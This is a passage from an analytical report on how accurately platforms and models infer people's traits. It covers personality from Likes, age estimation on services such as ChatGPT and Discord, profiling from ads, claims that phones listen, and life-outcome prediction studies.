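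Overall, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for the human judges. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.) A psychologist who had reviewed the study before publication put this in plainer terms in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, on the site of a company that sells personality tests. If you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends guess so 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%. Even these figures are generous. They come from halving the correlation and adding 50%, which works for yes-or-no traits. For scores that follow a bell curve, the chance of landing on the right side of the average is

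$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which gives 66% for friends and 69% for the computer, where a coin flip would get 50%.

The reviewer also noted that the two kinds of judgement overlapped very little. Friends' ratings still had a correlation of 0.42 with people's own scores after controlling for the computer's predictions, so friends knew things that the Likes didn't reveal, and the reverse was also true. The study also defined accuracy as agreement with people's views of themselves. This gives the computer an advantage over, for example, a brother who has noticed that someone is less patient than they believe, because liking a page is also a statement about oneself.

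Youyou and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the computer's personality judgements also predicted some other things about people, including their substance use and political attitudes, better than friends' judgements did. But Likes can indicate politics directly, without revealing anything about personality, so this doesn't show that the computer judged anyone's character more accurately.

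Later work suggests lower accuracy. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers that predicted personality from digital records. Only 20% reported using separate data for training, tuning and testing. Without that separation, a model can be tested on answers that were used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Among the papers that did report it, the highest credible correlations were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. Two different questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate more strongly, at 0.6 to 0.9. The few studies that checked found that predicted traits were less stable over time than people's own answers.

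The review also casts doubt on the 2013 study's claim that Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as the personality test itself. Likes predicted openness with a correlation of 0.43, and when people took the study's 20-question test twice, their two openness scores had a correlation of only 0.50. For most tests of these traits, that retest correlation is between 0.67 and 0.85, so Likes came close to matching the test as much because the test was unreliable as because the predictions were accurate.

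### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed it could target voters by personality. Its Facebook data came from another personality quiz, which collected information from roughly 87 million profiles, mostly those of quiz-takers' friends.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, seized the company's servers and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It found that the company had combined data from several commercial sources and used widely available methods to predict traits such as political affiliation. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but the regulator judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried that the company's publicity exaggerated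 its abilities. The regulator published no accuracy figure, so its judgement rests on documents and on the known tendency of models to perform better on their training data than on new data. Still, the company had every reason to keep evidence that its product worked, yet investigators with access to its files found staff doubting it.

In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully deceived the public in 26 statements about subjects including privacy, hate speech and its investigation of outside apps after the scandal. For example, Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about two apps out of thousands. On October 21 Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion. The jury had counted 43.9 million violations, and the legal maximum of $5,000 each would have brought the penalty to about $219.5 billion, but Mathew reduced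 the amount to about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

The size of the award depended on how many people live in New Mexico and how many statements were false, not on how accurate anyone's predictions were. The state argued that Facebook's statements had deceived the whole population, and jurors found 2.1 million violations on some counts (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). New Mexico estimated that the breach itself had exposed about 350,000 residents (ABC News' *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (2026)). Meta, which is expected to appeal, argued that the state hadn't shown that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered from them. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Cambridge Analytica could identify neurotic voters or whether its ads changed any votes.

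### Ads for gay men

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, regularly received Facebook ads aimed at gay people and invitations to gay events, although he hadn't stated his sexual orientation on his profile. According to the Austrian courts in *Schrems v. Meta*, a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, Facebook based the ads on an analysis of his and his friends' interests, not directly on their sexual orientation.

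An ad system that predicted clicks and had no category for sexuality would behave this way. Linkage could also explain it, because Meta received reports of visits to other companies' websites and apps. The case doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show how many straight men got the same ads. If Meta's system resembled the model built from Likes, more straight men than gay men would have got them.

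Schrems mentioned at a public panel discussion in 2019 that he was gay, and Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice whether this allowed Meta to use other data about his sexuality. In October 2024 the court ruled that, even if he had made his orientation public, this did not entitle Meta to collect further data about it from outside websites and apps and analyse them to target ads at him. The court also held that a platform must limit how long it uses personal data for advertising and which types it uses. Meta's use of such data can therefore be unlawful under EU law whether or not its guesses are accurate.

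### Who will like whom

Predicting that a man is attracted to men is much easier than predicting which man he will be attracted to. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tried to predict attraction to specific people in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). They gave about 350 single students more than 100 measures of their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then sent them on four-minute speed dates with students of the opposite sex.

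A person's interest in a date has three parts: how highly they rate people in general, how highly other people rate the date, and their particular attraction to that date. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 9, Anna rates everyone a point higher than most people do, and Ben gets half a point more than most men do. Her expected rating of him is then 6.5. If she gives him 8, the remaining 1.5 points are her particular attraction to him.

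Machine-learning models using the questionnaires could account for 4% to 18% of the differences in how keen people were on their dates in general, and 7% to 27% of the differences in how popular they were. They could not predict the third part with any combination of traits and preferences.

The failure may be partly due to small samples, because two people's answers can combine in an enormous number of ways. Dating apps also record whom each user has accepted or turned down, which is data the researchers lacked. But a matching service could predict those choices well mainly by learning who is popular and who says yes to nearly everyone. To show that it could predict attraction between two particular people, it would have to beat a forecast based on those two facts alone.

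## How well do platforms estimate a user's age?

Age is easier to check than personality or attraction, because everyone has a date of birth and most adults can prove theirs. Google has long guessed users' age brackets for advertisers, and since 2025 it has also estimated whether YouTube users are under 18. It does this "regardless of the birthdate in their account", according to Google's *Understanding YouTube’s Age Assurance Protections*, in countries including the US, the UK, Australia and Brazil. People it judges to be under 18 can't watch age-restricted videos, see only non-personalised ads, and have their new uploads set to private.

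### How the estimate works

To train a model that estimates age, a company needs accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, or thinks it knows. Most of those ages come from birth dates people entered at sign-up, and fewer come from identity documents or face scans. The model learns which patterns of activity distinguish under-18 accounts from adult ones and gives every account a probability of belonging to a minor. The company restricts accounts whose probability is above some threshold and lets adults appeal by proving their age.

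Self-declared and verified ages both have flaws as training data. A 15-year-old who claimed to be born in 1990 counts as an adult in the data, so the model partly learns to classify similar teenagers as adults. Verified ages are more reliable, but they come mostly from people with a reason to verify, such as adults trying to lift a restriction. The game platform Roblox first estimates a user's age from a selfie. A second model then tests whether the account's behaviour still fits that age, because the user might hand the account to a younger sibling (Roblox, 2026).

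| Service | Signals | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Searches, categories of videos watched | None |
| Instagram and Facebook | Posts, comments, photos, friends, login times | None |
| Discord | Account age, payment method, kinds of chat groups joined, activity | None |
| ChatGPT | Stated age, account age, times of day, general topics | About 12% of minors classed as adults (leaked) |

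Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* gives the signals for YouTube only as examples. OpenAI began using age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI was moving every under-18 user it could detect into a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, began sorting its users worldwide by age in September 2026. It says it doesn't use the content of messages to do this.

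Some of these signals, such as account age, require almost no prediction. Discord opened in 2015, so someone who joined that year at the age of eight would now be about 19. An account from that year almost certainly belongs to an adult, unless its first owner has given it away. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and a 13-year-old who joined immediately could still be 17. Account age alone can't show that a ChatGPT user is an adult, so OpenAI has to rely more on weaker signals.

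### Reading an age is not predicting it

Meta looks for users under 13, who aren't allowed on Facebook or Instagram, partly by analyzing what people write. Its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes software that searches posts, comments, bios and captions for birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. If a girl's friends have commented "happy 12th birthday" on her photo, Meta already has a record of her age that the software only has to find and interpret. A mention of seventh grade requires one more easy inference, since most American seventh-graders are 12 or 13.

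Age estimates based on users' posts can still be wrong. If a mother posts a picture of her son's birthday cake with 12 candles, the software might attribute his age to her. It also has no posts to analyze if a 12-year-old never posts, so a system of this kind could have high precision and low recall.

Fortune (2026) reports that Instagram also infers age from which posts people linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. For example, someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school, although a nurse on day shifts would show the same pattern. Meta also estimates age from height and bone structure in photos. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would combine all of these signals, so a high score might mostly reflect how many children announce their birthdays.

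Meta hasn't published accuracy data for its AI age checks for teens, according to the headline of eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. Meta announced the checks a few days after the European Commission preliminarily found that it had failed to keep under-13s off Facebook and Instagram in the EU, according to DW. That finding concerns children who got onto the platforms and doesn't measure how well any model detects them.

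### The one leaked figure

None of the four companies appears to have published an error rate. The 12% figure for ChatGPT comes from a Wall Street Journal report about OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the 12% is a share of minors, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI has since postponed adult mode indefinitely.

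The leak didn't include the share of adults whom the system misclassifies as minors. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so each percentage point would affect around 8 million adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and objected to having to give up privacy to get out. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges only that the system "is not perfect".

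Discord says it can determine age groups "at an accuracy level matching what's possible with biometrics", but this claim includes no figure, and face scans also make mistakes, especially near the age limit. Discord also says that more than 90% of users won't be asked to confirm their age. That percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because a system that classified every user as an adult would never need to ask anyone. Earlier in 2026, Discord promised to publish its methodology before the worldwide launch, in response to users who didn't want to rely on its assurances.

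### Moving the threshold

A company can miss fewer minors with the same model by restricting accounts at a lower estimated probability that the user is a minor, but it will then restrict more adults. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them minors, which is close to ChatGPT's share if the figures above are right. Suppose also that its model has an AUC of 0.96, better than most of the models in this report, and that scores follow the same bell curves as in the depression example.

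| Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Share of restricted accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 44,000 (5%) | 65% |
| 12,000 (12%) | 83,000 (9%) | 51% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 177,000 (20%) | 35% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 388,000 (43%) | 20% |

Cutting the number of missed minors from 12,000 to 5,000 restricts another 94,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor found. Cutting it from 5,000 to 1,000 restricts about 53 more adults for each extra minor found. These numbers depend on the assumed AUC. A better model would restrict fewer adults for any given number of missed minors, but only a model that separates the two groups perfectly could eliminate both errors.

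Platforms can lose money by misjudging a user's age in either direction. A platform that mistakes a minor for an adult can face lawsuits and fines. Restricting an adult by mistake annoys a customer and reduces advertising income, since YouTube can't personalise that person's ads and ChatGPT shows none in accounts it places in the teen version. OpenAI says in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it isn't confident about someone's age. It has therefore chosen to accept more wrongly restricted adults, but it doesn't disclose how many.

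Discord's model estimates the probability that a user is an adult and labels them an adult or a teenager only when its confidence is high enough, according to Antipov (2026), in *Discord теперь сам решает, взрослый вы или подросток*. Everyone else, including most new users, goes into a third group, "Unconfirmed". This keeps Discord from labeling a 30-year-old a teenager on little evidence. But unconfirmed users can't open age-restricted content either, so the third group reduces the number of wrong labels more than the number of adults who lose access. In the UK, Discord doesn't use the model to set anyone's age group, and people who want adult content have to confirm their age.

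The miss rate also depends on whether it includes minors who gave their real age. ChatGPT's model uses a user's stated age as one of its inputs, and people who say they are under 18 get the teen protections automatically. If 60,000 of the 100,000 minors in the example gave their real age, the model would be needed only for the 40,000 who claimed to be adults. Missing 12,000 of those would be a 30% miss rate. The reports of the leak don't make clear which group OpenAI's 12% describes.

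### Twelve, seventeen and eighteen

Platforms can tell a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old much more easily than a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A 12-year-old and a 40-year-old differ in schooling, friends, working hours and tastes, but a person's viewing need not change when they turn 18.

Suppose a model estimates age in years, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so that about two thirds of its estimates are within three years of the truth. Given a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old, it would practically always rank the older one higher. Given two people one year apart, it would do so only about 59% of the time:

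$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{3\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.59$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and the √2 accounts for errors in both estimates. So a model that is excellent across all ages would be only slightly better than chance at the age limit it is used to enforce.

An overall error rate is therefore not very informative unless the company breaks it down by age. Suppose a service has equal numbers of users aged 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, and its model mistakes 2%, 3%, 6%, 14% and 35% of them for adults. The average is 12%, the same as the leaked figure, and most of the mistakes involve people who will be adults within a year. If the model instead made this mistake for 12% of users at every age, the average would be the same, but about one 13-year-old in eight would get the adult version, which would be far more worrying.

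A model can also look more accurate than it is when it is tested on a population of mixed ages. If most of a service's adults are over 30, the model can misclassify only a small share of adults as minors and still restrict a large share of the 18- and 19-year-olds, who are also the adults least likely to have an old account or a credit card to prove their age.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

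Adult ChatGPT users who are mistaken for minors can appeal by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona tells OpenAI the result and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

Appeals could give a company good evidence of how many adults its system has mistaken for minors. Each successful appeal confirms one such mistake, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum. The true number is higher because some adults won't send a selfie and others never notice the restriction. But appeals provide no evidence about minors mistaken for adults, since a 16-year-old whom the system treats as an adult has no reason to complain. To estimate how many minors it has missed, a company would have to verify the ages of a random sample of the accounts it had classed as adult, and some of the minors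 in that sample would refuse.

An appeal doesn't perfectly establish a user's age either, because a face scan is also an estimate and a teenager could borrow a parent's credit card. In February 2026, users found a way to fool k-ID, the verification system Discord uses for some of its checks, according to Antipov.

Shared accounts are a different problem, because the model can correctly detect a child's viewing on an account whose owner has valid proof of being an adult. Android Authority quotes a YouTube user who lets relatives' children watch their shows while babysitting and has had a Google account for about 20 years. YouTube has said that it doesn't judge anyone by one kind of video in isolation, and that Pokémon, Minecraft and anime "are for everyone". In this case the age of the account should be enough to identify the owner as an adult, but a 19-year-old who shares a newer account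 with a little brother would be harder to classify correctly.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Age estimates have mattered more in Australia since December 2025, when a law began requiring large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The hard cases are 15- and 16-year-olds, who are less likely than 18-year-olds to have a driving licence or credit card that could help confirm their age.

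Before the law took effect, the government commissioned a trial of age-checking technology. The trial's 2025 report concluded that such checks could work but that no single method suited every situation. The trial covered inference from behaviour and other signals, as well as documents and face scans. But it mainly examined products from specialist vendors, and it provides no error rates for the models that YouTube or Instagram run on their own users.

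The government's first enforcement figures, announced in January 2026, put the number of accounts that platforms had removed or restricted at about 4.7 million. Many of these presumably belonged to children who had given their real age, so platforms didn't need to infer it. Nor can we calculate recall, the share of underage users that platforms caught, because the figure counts accounts rather than children, many children had several accounts, and nobody knows how many accounts the platforms missed.

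Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, found that platforms differed widely in whether they looked for young users at all. eWeek reports that TikTok, Twitch, Snapchat and YouTube were already using tools to detect users under 13, but Meta's platforms weren't on the list. Meta already had the data on friends, posts and login times that its newer system uses, so its absence from the list reflects its priorities more than the limits of its data.

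## What do the ads people see reveal about them?

Platforms keep their estimates about users private, but the ads those estimates help choose appear on users' screens, where outsiders can see them. If an outsider can infer a person's traits from those ads, the system that delivered them was using those traits or something closely related to them.

### Six traits from 435,314 ads

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider can work out people's traits from the ads they see. The data came from Australian volunteers who had answered questions about themselves and installed a browser plug-in that saved the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. After filtering, the data covered 435,314 ads shown to 891 people in 63,864 sessions.

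A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first wrote a description of each ad, including its message, category and brands. It then used the descriptions from one session to guess six traits of the person who had seen the ads, and gave its reasons. Finally, it used all its notes on a person to make an overall guess. Nobody trained it on people whose traits were known.

Chen and colleagues compared the results with a simple rule, which was to guess whatever is most common among Australians. That rule scored only 36% on gender, because women are a slight majority in the census but nearly two thirds of the volunteers were men. Always guessing "man" would have scored 64%. The paper's table of participants allows the same check for every trait:

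| Trait | Commonest in Australia | Commonest among the volunteers | Language model | Gain over the volunteers' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 64% | 75% | 11 points |
| Age (7 brackets) | 21% | 21% | 41% | 20 points |
| Employment (3 groups) | 57% | 57% | 62% | 5 points |
| Party (5 options) | 3% | 37% | 40% | 3 points |
| Education (3 levels) | 22% | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
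| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 16% | 9% | −7 points |

The party result looks dramatic only because the 3% baseline came from guessing the conservative Coalition, which 28 of the 891 volunteers supported. With a sample this size, a gain of three points could easily be chance. The paper's abstract lists party, employment and education as traits that the model can "accurately reconstruct", but those are the three on which the model gained least, apart from income.

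The stricter baseline is a little unfair because the model had no information that most of the volunteers were men. For gender, it also obscures how much the ads reveal. The paper reports an accuracy of 74.88% and an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, averaged over the two genders) of 74.87%. Both figures can be true only if the model correctly labelled nearly all the women and about 61% of the men. It seems to have labelled people as women unless their ads pointed clearly to a man, so its "man" labels were almost always right and its "woman" labels were right about 59% of the time. If it correctly labelled the same shares of women and men in a population with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 80%, against 50% for guessing.

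The model also predicted age well from the ads. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.85 brackets, compared with 1.63 for always guessing the middle bracket. For income, its average error was 2.73 brackets, compared with 3.07 for the middle guess, so the ads revealed a little about income, but far too little to identify anyone's bracket.

Newer models might do better. On 100 single sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified gender correctly 60% of the time, six human judges averaged 74%, and GPT-5 reached 76%. A session contained about seven ads on average, so GPT-5 identified gender from a few minutes of ads as accurately as the older model did from a person's whole history. But GPT-5 identified political party correctly only 25% of the time, which is worse than always guessing Labor.

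Gender and age, the traits that the ads revealed most clearly, are ones that people give Facebook when they sign up and that advertisers can target. The ads may therefore mostly reveal what people told Facebook, and the study can't separate this from anything Facebook inferred. The weak results for income and party also don't show that Facebook's models lack that information. Most ads are for things that people of any party buy, so a ranking model could estimate someone's politics well without the estimate often affecting which ads they see.

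Even a modest leak could matter because a language model can read ads cheaply, at 1/223 of the cost of human judges by Chen and colleagues' estimate. They also point out that ad blockers and coupon finders already have permission to read the pages a person visits, so a dishonest one could collect the ads without looking suspicious.

### How an ad aimed at everyone reaches mostly men

The ads people see can depend on their gender or race even if no advertiser asks for that. Suppose a lumber company bids $1 per click for an ad aimed at all adults, and the platform's model predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Leaving out the quality score, the ad is worth 1.2 cents in an auction to reach a man and 0.8 cents in one to reach a woman. If the value of the best competing ad is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 cents, the lumber ad wins 87.5% of the slots for men and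 37.5% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, its audience is 70% male. If everyone had seen the ad, only 60% of those who clicked would have been men, so the auction has enlarged the difference.

A lopsided audience doesn't prove that this happened, because women may have cost more to reach or spent less time online that day. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, explain that auditors get around this problem by running two ads at the same time, targeted at the same audience. Prices and online habits affect both ads equally, so a difference in who sees them comes from how the algorithm treats the ads.

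Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in the 2019 audit *Discrimination through optimization*. They bought Facebook ads for several kinds of job and targeted them all at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Imana and colleagues concluded from a later audit that differences in people's qualifications don't explain the skew in job ads.

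These are group averages, so someone who assumed that a viewer of the lumber ad was white would be wrong 28% of the time.

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over skews in who sees its ads, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to reduce them. Its correction system started with housing ads in January 2023 and covered job and credit ads later that year. To check whether an ad's audience is skewed by race, Meta has to estimate the audience's racial make-up. It does this openly, using people's names and locations, a method known to misclassify many people.

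Auditors who infer race in the same way can miss skew. Suppose an ad reaches 20% of one group and 10% of another, but a fifth of the people on each of the auditor's lists belong to the other group. The auditor will measure 18% and 12%, so a twofold difference will look 1.5-fold. Imana and colleagues show in simulations that this error can hide a skew completely when the sample or the skew is small, and they give a correction.

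### Traits from recommendation lists

Recommendations are a cleaner test of inference, because a recommender may receive only data on behaviour. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained a recommender on public records of what people had rated, played or read, without giving it anyone's gender, age or job. They then tried to recover those traits from the 20 items it recommended to each person.

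Their most detailed results use MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. They tested several levels of access, from an outsider who has only people's lists, and some other users' traits to learn from, to an analyst who also has the viewing records of up to 90% of other users. In the full MovieLens data, 72% of users are men, 35% are aged 25 to 34 and 13% are students, so the commonest answers set a high bar:

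| Trait | Always the commonest answer | Lists only, best result | Most access, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 13% | 21% |

An outsider with only the lists did no better than someone who guessed that every user was a male student of about 30. With more data, the outsider did moderately better. The best scores on the other data sets were 65% for gender from music, 68% for gender from a feed of news, videos and ads, and 24% for age from books.

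So recommendations based only on a person's film taste still contain some information about their age and work. But Zhang and Liu built the recommender themselves. A commercial one, with years of behavioural data and many more signals, could reveal more, or less if it recommends the same popular items to everybody.

### Do phones listen?

Many people think they see well-targeted ads because their phone listens to them. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of citizens' views on recommender systems, quotes several people who believed this, including one who felt it is "like my phone is secretly listening". At a 2018 hearing, a US senator told Mark Zuckerberg that he heard this claim all the time, even from his own staff. Zuckerberg replied, "We don't do that", according to a transcript in Mobile Dev Memo.

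To look for such recordings, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Panoptispy*, collected 17,260 Android apps, about 44% of which asked for permission to use the microphone. They ran 9,100 of the apps most likely to make them on real phones, while software tapped the screen at random for up to 16 minutes, and searched everything the apps sent out for sound, image and video files. They found no app sending audio, but some sent pictures and videos of the phone's screen to outside companies, which required no permission on Android.

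The study's method could have missed some kinds of listening. The software couldn't log in to apps, so it never used a social network as a member would, and the study didn't cover what apps do in the background. The search also couldn't recognise raw, uncompressed sound. It would have missed an eavesdropping app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text, as two voice assistants in the study did.

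In 2019, the security company Wandera played pet food ads to phones with many apps' permissions switched on, and left the same phones in a silent room for comparison. New Atlas reports that no pet food ads appeared on the phones, and that their data use, battery use and background activity hardly differed between the rooms. Sending 16 hours of compressed speech a day would take about 170 megabytes, which a test like this should detect. But if phones transcribed the speech and sent only text, a day's conversation would take well under one megabyte, so only the battery figures are evidence against that. The test was also small, and both studies are several years old.

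Companies have used phone microphones for advertising. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research that found 234 Android apps constantly listening for ultrasonic tones, which people can't hear. Websites and shops played these tones so that companies could track where people went and what they looked at. That finding doesn't suggest that the apps followed conversations.

Voice assistants are a better-documented concern. They listen for a phrase that wakes them and sometimes start recording by mistake. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025), a research review, concludes that devices have recorded private conversations in some documented cases, often through these assistants. Apple settled a lawsuit over recordings by Siri without admitting fault, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. An accidental recording doesn't show that anyone used it to choose an ad.

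Speaking *to* a device is different, and there the suspicion is sometimes correct. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), researchers gave Amazon's speakers artificial owners, such as one who used only fashion apps, and found that the interests inferred from this use shaped ads on the web. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads, as Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reports. The assistant is also built into Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses. Someone who asks it about sofas and then sees sofa ads may have found a real connection, though the person told Meta about the sofa. (What assistants infer from such conversations has a section of its own.)

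### The company that claimed to listen

In 2023 the American company Cox Media Group seemed to confirm the fear. Its website said, "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You", according to Gizmodo. Its product, Active Listening, would supposedly let a small business reach people who had just complained aloud about their air conditioner. In sales material quoted by PPC Land (2026), salespeople cited "570 different data sources", said that voice made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour they processed, and offered exclusive territories of 10 or 20 miles around a business.

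After investigating, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms were buying lists of e-mail addresses from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. Most of the addresses belonged to people outside the territories, elsewhere in the country. In May 2026 the three firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the orders against them became final in August. Cox said that an outside vendor had written the promotional material and that Cox had dropped the product, according to Quartz (2026).

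In 2024, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that "active listening" was just an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting (recalled in Willison, 2026). According to the FTC, the product was cruder than that. The case doesn't prove that no other company listens, but it removes what looked like the best evidence that one did.

### How an ad can match a conversation

In October 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that the app uses phone microphones to eavesdrop on users. Storyboard18's *Instagram CEO Adam Mosseri denies using phone microphones to eavesdrop on users* lists the other explanations he gave for the ads people see. Mosseri has an obvious interest in denying eavesdropping, but the mechanisms he described exist whether or not his denial is true.

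In *retargeting*, an advertiser shows ads to people who have already visited its website. For example, a woman looks at air fryers on a store's website on Monday, mentions them to a friend on Tuesday and sees an ad for one on Wednesday. She sees the ad because a tracking pixel on the website reported her visit, but she may attribute it to the conversation, which she remembers better.

The search may also have been someone else's. If she tells her husband about air fryers and he looks them up at home, the shop receives the IP address they share, and a system that matches people partly by IP address may show her the ad. Friends can have a similar effect, because Instagram uses the interests of a person's friends. In these cases the conversation did cause the ad, through another person's search.

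A conversation that seems to trigger an ad can itself be the result of an earlier ad for the same product. People scroll past ads without consciously noticing them, and this "actually affects what you talk about later", as Mosseri put it in remarks quoted by NDTV.

That leaves chance, which produces more matches than most people would expect. The Australian volunteers saw about 6.8 ads per session on Facebook. At that rate, someone who opens apps with ads ten times a day sees about 2,000 ads a month. Suppose that ads cover 2,000 topics as specific as "air fryers" or "hotels in Lisbon", all equally common, and that a person has mentioned 20 of these topics in the past two days. If the ads have nothing to do with the conversations, the expected number of matches in a month is

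$$2{,}000 \times \frac{20}{2{,}000} = 20$$

Most of these matches will go unnoticed or seem unremarkable. The stories that people retell involve a topic they had never searched for. If one of the 20 topics fits that description, there will be one such match a month. A person who pays attention to one ad in ten will notice an average of 1.2 of these matches a year, and has a 70% chance of noticing at least one in a year (1 − *e*^(−1.2)).

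The number of topics is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. With 20,000 topics instead of 2,000, the yearly chance falls to 11%, but 110,000 people in every million would still see an ad that matched a conversation. Real ads should match more often than this, because ads and conversations both follow people's interests.

Such stories would be common even if no phone ever listened, so hearing another one should hardly change anyone's mind. An experiment could be more convincing. Tom's Guide's *Is your phone spying on you?* suggests choosing a topic with no connection to one's life, such as a purple accordion, talking about it near the phone for several days and watching for ads. But with only one topic, a matching ad could be a coincidence, and someone who has been talking about accordions for days is more likely to notice ads for them. In a better test, a friend would write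 down 20 obscure topics, and the phone's owner would draw ten at random to say aloud and never type any of the 20. The friend would then count the ads for all 20 without knowing which ten were spoken.

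## How predictable are lives when the data are nearly complete?

Amazon orders reveal almost nothing about who has lost a job or got divorced, perhaps because purchases cover only a small part of a person's life, as do Likes and ads. Social scientists have run a fairer test by giving prediction teams some of the most complete records of ordinary lives that exist.

### Six outcomes, 160 teams

The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000, many of whom had unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and visited the families' homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that used these data. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, mostly from before the child turned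 ten, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household suffered material hardship or an eviction, and whether the child's main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone:

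$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average in the training data. Suppose two children have grade averages of 2 and 4, and the training average is 3. Predicting 3 for both gives squared errors of 1 each. A model that predicts 2.5 and 3.5 has squared errors of 0.25 each, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A model that predicts 2.9 and 3.1 has an R² of only 0.19.

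The best R² in the contest was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes, including eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of the training families faced eviction. An R² of 0.05 means the model barely distinguished these families from the rest. If its probabilities were right on average, it would have given families who later faced eviction an average risk of about 11%, and the others about 6%.

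A model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams used widely different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the teams mostly failed on the same families.

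The contest covered only six outcomes, and about six years separated most of the data from those outcomes. It shows that using thousands of good survey questions instead of four can improve predictions only slightly, but a more continuous record might help more.

### Danish lives as sentences

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues argued in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) that individual lives are predictable when the data are detailed enough. Their model, life2vec, used Danish government registers of work, income and hospital care from 2008 to 2015.

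The model represents a life as a text in which each record is a short sentence of tokens. One month's pay might read "banking, Køge, income in the 95th percentile, manager", and a hospital visit might give a diagnosis and its urgency. Each sentence also includes the person's age and the date. The model first learned to fill in hidden tokens, much as a language model does with missing words. It arranged the 100 income tokens in the right order without being given their meanings. In a second stage, it learned to predict which people would die in the four years from January 2016.

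News reports said that life2vec was 78% accurate. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), which developed the model, explained that this figure applies to a balanced sample, in which deaths and survivals count equally, as if half the people had died. The researchers used this measure because more than 95% of the people in the test, who were 35 to 65 years old, survived, so a program that always predicted survival would have been more than 95% accurate.

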